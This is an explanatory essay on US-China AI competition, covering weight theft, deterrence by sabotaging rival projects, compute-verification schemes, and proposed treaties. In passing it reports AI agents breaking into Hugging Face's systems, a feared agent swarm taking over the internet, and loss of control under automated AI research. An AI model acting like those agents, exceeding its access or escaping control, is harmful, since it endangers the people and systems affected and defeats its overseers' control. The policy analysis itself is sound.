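Supporters of racing also argue that slowing AI would slow safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study and to assist them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next arrives. Both points can be true, so a leader would do best to reach a model worth studying and then wait, which is difficult if a rival is close behind.

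### Theft and copying

A lead can also disappear overnight if someone steals the model's weights. Aschenbrenner complained that American laboratories were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. They doubt that companies could reach level four or five with a few months' work.

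Copying is slower but already common. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot of routing nearly 300,000 user requests through Claude and passing off the answers as its own. China calls such American accusations groundless. Anthropic says its defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways round them. Chinese developers can still see and train on the code that American models write and the tools they use.

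So the lead might grow towards 13 months if the defences hold, or drop to nearly nothing after one successful theft. But a thief would not get the victim's chips, so the Americans could use their greater computing power to pull ahead again, unless the stolen model was already good enough to decide the contest.

### Would winning be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the winner gaining enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this by imagining numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might be able to defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a lead of a few months would not be enough for dominance.

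A country also has to turn a better model into something it can fight with. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that drones need minerals, factories and trained units as well as software. China is very strong in manufacturing, so an American lead in models might not give the United States more drones. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, told Axios that he measures success by market share, which a rival can win back (*Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025).

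The best reply is that AI could speed up its own development. A small lead might then become a huge one within months, and the leader could make weapons such as computer viruses without building new factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is an open question. But Katzke and Futerman point out that such speed would leave the winner little time to learn how to control its system.

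Whether getting there first would bring a decisive advantage affects which game the countries are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the racing view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 to reflect the dangers, but each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Doubts about a decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone. Once it falls below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each country does better by holding back if the other does too.

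### Does strength bring rivals to the table?

*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports Bessent's view that Beijing is interested in talks because America leads. The timing doesn't fit this very well. In May 2024, when NDTV describes the American lead as comfortable, the Chinese delegation in Geneva treated runaway AI as almost theoretical. The two governments went further in 2026, when the gap was smaller. Fear of what models such as Mythos can do may explain the change better.

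The history of nuclear arms control is also evidence against Bessent's argument. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only America had the bomb, and accepted arms limits once neither side could expect to win.

A lead can still be useful if the leader is willing to trade part of it. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told reporters that in return for cooperation, China would like Washington to remove "containment measures" such as export controls. But those controls help keep America ahead, and few people who want the largest possible lead would give them up.

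### Free societies and global enforcers

It is reasonable to prefer that a democracy wins the race. Voters and courts can remove leaders who abuse their power, and a dictatorship with superintelligence might never have to face either. But a democracy could win and then fall to a coup by whoever ran the system, as Katzke and Futerman fear. Altman names the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI. A critic of the entente, writing in Current Affairs, calls its division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

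The physicist Max Tegmark objects on other grounds, arguing in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is contrary to America's own security interests. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so even if the democracies won the race, they would lose control of the AGI.

Supporters of racing can answer that the alternative is also dangerous. A global authority able to stop anyone from building superintelligence would have to monitor every large data centre and overrule any government. Its staff could become tyrants, or a powerful state could take control of it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could last much longer than past dictatorships, because its subjects would have no freer countries to compare it with.

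This is a serious objection to Bess's world federation, which would have military means of dealing with cheats. It is weaker against inspectors who can only report what they find. It also applies to the racers' own plan, since a country with a decisive advantage would be a global enforcer too, and other nations would have no vote, veto or treaty to restrain it.

### How Amodei's position changed

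In 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to build AI quickly, but by September 2026 he wanted them to slow down. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models.

The attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing part in its own development changed his mind. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

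Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and that Chinese projects could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Amodei therefore wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead, and he still wants that lead to be "as large as possible". Kumari reports that he expects tighter chip controls and better security to widen it over three to five years, which is slow for a danger he thinks could arrive within a year.

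So the entente has become a way to make caution possible, with global agreements as a further step. He thinks governments could start by banning certain dangerous uses, but that a broad limit on speed would be much harder because the reward for cheating could be enormous. China's foreign ministry dismissed his call as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think Beijing may reconsider if its own companies' models begin to behave dangerously.

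### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest, but they think a state that tried to get it alone would fail. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. Less than two months before the paper came out, according to Transformer, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

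They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the usual name for the superpowers' nuclear stalemate. It works like this:

1. A state makes a bid for superintelligence. It threatens its rivals' survival whether it keeps control of the system or loses it.
2. The rivals find out by spying, for instance through a security flaw in employees' phones.
3. They sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt its training, then attack its power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb its data centres.
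4. The state cannot prevent this. Putting the data centres underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff.
5. Every state knows this, so none makes the bid.

Several of their proposals come from nuclear strategy. States would agree not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. They would also build data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos.

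The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state would face sabotage for trying to build the weapon, not retaliation for using it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but the worm only delayed Iran's programme. They also mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, which suggests that a government may accept a rival's new weapon rather than risk a war.

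To deter racing, sabotage must also leave the racer worse off than joint restraint would. In the earlier worked example with a catastrophe cost of 1, racing alone was worth 0.70 and joint restraint 0.50. If sabotage only returned both countries to parity, a state would lose nothing by trying to race. If being sabotaged lowered its payoff by a further 0.20, it would hold back once the chance of successful sabotage exceeded 50%.

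### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A state might fail to notice a rival's project, especially if the crucial advance is a better algorithm running in an ordinary data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules, though they call this idea speculative. Spies can also raise false alarms, as the missile gap showed, and here a false alarm could lead to an attack.

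It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. AI improves gradually, and the same data centre can serve customers one month and train a dangerous model the next. Hendrycks and colleagues see particular danger in fully automated AI research, where AI systems design their successors without people. They think loss of control is likely if states let this research run at full speed. But they also say a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, so the most nervous government sets the threshold. They list setting thresholds among the problems with no clean technical solution.

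The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance which steps they would take and in what order, and to develop cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles. Some of these attacks would look like ordinary training failures, which makes retaliation less likely, but a state that doesn't know it was sabotaged may try again.

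Their theory also conflicts with Amodei's plan. They say superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, so a lead "as large as possible" would give China the strongest reason to attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

Beijing's public reaction in September 2026 does not fit the theory well. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to find automated AI research intolerable, but when Amodei's essay described the beginnings of it, Beijing dismissed the essay instead of threatening the American projects. Beijing may have been hiding its fear, or may already be sabotaging the projects in secret. But if it does not believe that superintelligence is near, it has no reason to threaten anyone over it, and no such threat deters American companies.

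## Agreements that rivals can check

Rivals could also stop each other from racing by agreeing on limits, which would be much safer than sabotage. To change the choice between racing and restraint, such an agreement has to meet four conditions:

1. It defines the forbidden act so clearly that both sides would recognize it.
2. Each side can detect a violation before the cheat profits from it.
3. Cheating costs more than it is likely to gain.
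4. Each side is better off in the agreement than outside it.

Superintelligence is hard to define, and nobody can measure it before it exists, so proposals usually limit something inspectors can count, such as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose that a country gains g by cheating if nobody notices, and loses l if inspectors catch it in time. If p is the chance that they catch it, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pl on average. It does not pay if

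pl > (1 − p)g, or p > g/(g + l)

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya states the same rule in words: the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence.

In the earlier worked example with a catastrophe cost of 1, a country gains 0.20 by racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch it and both countries then race, it loses 0.375. Cheating therefore leaves the country worse off on average if the chance of detection is above 35%. If the gain from secret racing were ten times as large, the chance would have to be above 84%. An extra penalty of 1, perhaps from sanctions, would lower that threshold to 59%.

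Inspectors also have to catch a secret project quickly, before it gives a country so large a lead that nobody can punish it. If they have a 10% chance each month of noticing a project, they will catch a year-long project 72% of the time, but a three-month project only 27% of the time.

When the loss from a catastrophe is 3, the contest becomes an assurance game and checks have a different purpose. Inspectors can then give each country enough confidence in its partner to hold back, even if the agreement has no penalties.

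A government can also make its restraint conditional, promising to hold back as long as its rival does and to race otherwise, much like the grim trigger described earlier. For this to work, the rival must also believe that the government will keep its side. OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is a small example of a conditional commitment. Two governments could start with similarly small commitments and build up to larger ones, so that neither risks much at each step.

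### Five kinds of check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by what they require. A country can use some, such as spying, on its own, while others need access for inspectors or an agreement about hardware.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the inspectors' job into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the computing a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country is not doing more computing in secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that nuclear inspectors similarly check each state's declared stock of nuclear material.

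| Check | What it can show | What it can miss | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | How many chips a country has, and where | Hidden chips, and what any chip is doing | Few, mainly the size and location of data centres | Inspectors could start now |
| Monitoring data centres and power use | Roughly how much computing a site does | Projects smaller than the margin of error | Few from power meters, more from devices that read data traffic | Partly ready, since engineers still have to develop and test much of the equipment |
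| Inspecting training records | Which models, data and code a site used | Work on chips outside the system | Models, code and customers' data | Mostly designs on paper |
| Evaluators inside companies | What unreleased models can do | Models the company hides, and dangers that tests don't measure | How capable a company's best models are | Two American companies have promised it, but rival states have no equivalent |
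| Protecting whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Small or very loyal teams | Whatever the whistleblower knows | Governments could start now |

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for concentrating on computing power because frontier AI requires it and large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure that none are removed.

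Future chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths must be within 300 km of the server. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

Chips that companies bought before the agreement are harder to find. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), points out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Old chips can therefore remain dangerous even if every new one is monitored.

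**Data centres and power use.** Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers. Power meters let inspectors estimate how much computing a site did and compare this with what its owner declared. If the estimate is accurate to within 5%, the owner of a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, those 5,000 chips could do about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. That is about ten times the figure Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025.

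Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips can send data to each other. This would slow training much more than chatbot use, because chips that train a model together exchange large updates, while a chatbot's answers are short. Sending an update of a trillion bytes at ten million bytes a second would take about 28 hours. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because inspectors would not need to see any code, but warn that developers are getting better at training one model across scattered sites.

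**Training records.** Cankaya proposes a way to check what chips have been doing without showing the inspectors the data:

1. Devices on the cables between chips turn the data traffic into short codes, which would no longer match if anyone changed the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the codes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose random portions of the record.
4. The owner feeds the data for those portions into isolated computers, which check it and report only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

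Random checks are effective because a cheat has to escape every one of them. If inspectors check one computation in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching a country that runs 1,000 forbidden ones, and a 99% chance if it runs 5,000. But neither side would trust a checking computer its rival had built, so Cankaya would have several computers from different makers repeat the work and compare their results.

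Mismatches can also come from faulty equipment. At two million checks a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms every day. If the inspectors treat every alarm as cheating, the agreement will collapse, but if they excuse them all, a cheat can blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms.

**Evaluators inside companies.** Evaluators inside a company can test models before release, when outsiders may not know the models exist. An evaluator working for a rival state would also need proof that the model on the test computer is the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a protected area of the chip could confirm the model's identity while keeping its code secret. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a powerful state, and say that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. The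 results could also reveal that two rivals are nearly level, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

How useful whistleblowers are depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 people know. Each person's chance of reporting can be much lower in a dictatorship, as the long secrecy of the Soviet germ-weapons programme suggests. Whistleblowers need protection in democracies too. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI companies have in some cases suppressed them.

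Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of work, but that inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology. A government frightened enough to let foreign inspectors into its data centres could therefore sign an agreement sooner than one that refuses.

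### More efficient algorithms

Limits on computing power become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² a little over four years from now.

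The draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. After three years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. One discovery of that size could, with little warning, make a well-chosen limit far too high.

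Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues prefer to restrict research into better algorithms. They think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. The research restriction is probably the hardest part of their treaty to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea without a data centre and then take it abroad without carrying any files or equipment.

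### Two designs for a treaty

The main alternative to MIRI's draft is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, released in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
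|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, potentially for decades | Slow progress down and use advanced AI to solve the safety problem |
| Training | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, with approval and monitoring above 10²² | A limit on ability that the United States and China raise together |
| Chips | Groups of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent only in monitored sites | All known chips in data centres that both countries can audit |
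| Control | A US–China council that can admit other members | The United States and China, with other countries as observers who share the benefits |

MIRI's draft agreement allows people to keep using existing models. It limits new training to 10²⁴ operations, a low limit chosen because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. Such a low limit is hard to check. Baker and colleagues studied ways to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, but much smaller runs could exceed the limit, since 2,000 chips could do about 10²⁵ operations in two months. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on finding the chips themselves.

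In Plan A, the two countries would control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to audited data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Companies would keep training models in these data centres and selling them. In the mid-2030s, they would pause development when models were at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those models to work out how to control more capable ones.

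The planners estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. They expect that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the missing 1.5%. That timeline probably relies on slower progress in algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, 1.5% of today's chips could do the work of all of them in just under four years.

The deal could also collapse for political reasons, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did after the United States left it in 2018. Plan A therefore aims to solve the safety problem within a decade or two. MIRI's draft agreement would stay in force as long as necessary, but Scher and colleagues admit that this may not be practical.

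China has a fairly clear reason to join either agreement, because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States would give up its lead. If an American government saw little danger in AI, the situation would be close to the deadlock described earlier. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to change that government's mind, but it would first have to believe the estimate.

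A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement similarly objects that Plan A assumes politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. The reader adds that politicians who held this view would probably take over the AI companies rather than leave such a technology in private hands. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* fears that even if inspectors found evidence of a danger, the people in charge could explain it away, as officials in Moscow wanted to do with Alibek's findings in 1991.

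Other critics fear surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A's rules apply to chip factories, buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. This answer is less convincing for MIRI's draft, which also restricts researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think a race is more dangerous because it could leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence.

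Enforcement is easier against small countries than against the two leaders, the United States and China. Under MIRI's draft, members could answer a violation with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the offender's project. The two leaders together could probably stop most other countries this way. But if one of them broke the agreement, the other could do little without risking war, except end the agreement and race.

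Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building. But they also want AI development to stop before AI can do much of the work of developing its successors, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. Amodei's September essay suggests there may not be much time for slow stages.

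### What governments have agreed

Governments can talk about a danger, warn each other of accidents, or limit what they do. The United States and China have mostly talked, and have recently agreed to exchange warnings:

| Meeting | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks on AI | Talking |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A limit, but with no inspections |
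| Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026 | More communication about AI risks | Talking |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Talking and warning |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, humans should take part in major military decisions | A limit, but with no announced way to check it |

In Geneva, China objected to export controls but also said it was ready to help build a global framework for AI. After the meeting in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each government would tell the other.

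A warning channel would not slow either country's AI development, but it could keep an accident from leading to retaliation. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack unless it was warned quickly. But the warning would reveal an embarrassing failure, and governments often hide those, as the Soviet authorities did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

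Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough. News reports of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue.

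The most specific result comes from Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major military operation should begin without a human. These rules differ, since a drone that picks its own target would break the first but perhaps not the second. An officer who approved a machine's recommendations without reading them might satisfy both. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports more generally that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

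Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence each year but do not prescribe policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states and plans to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can inspect a data centre or limit what a country builds. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

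The panel could still make a treaty more likely by persuading both governments that the danger is large, because neither would then want to cheat if it knew the other was holding back.
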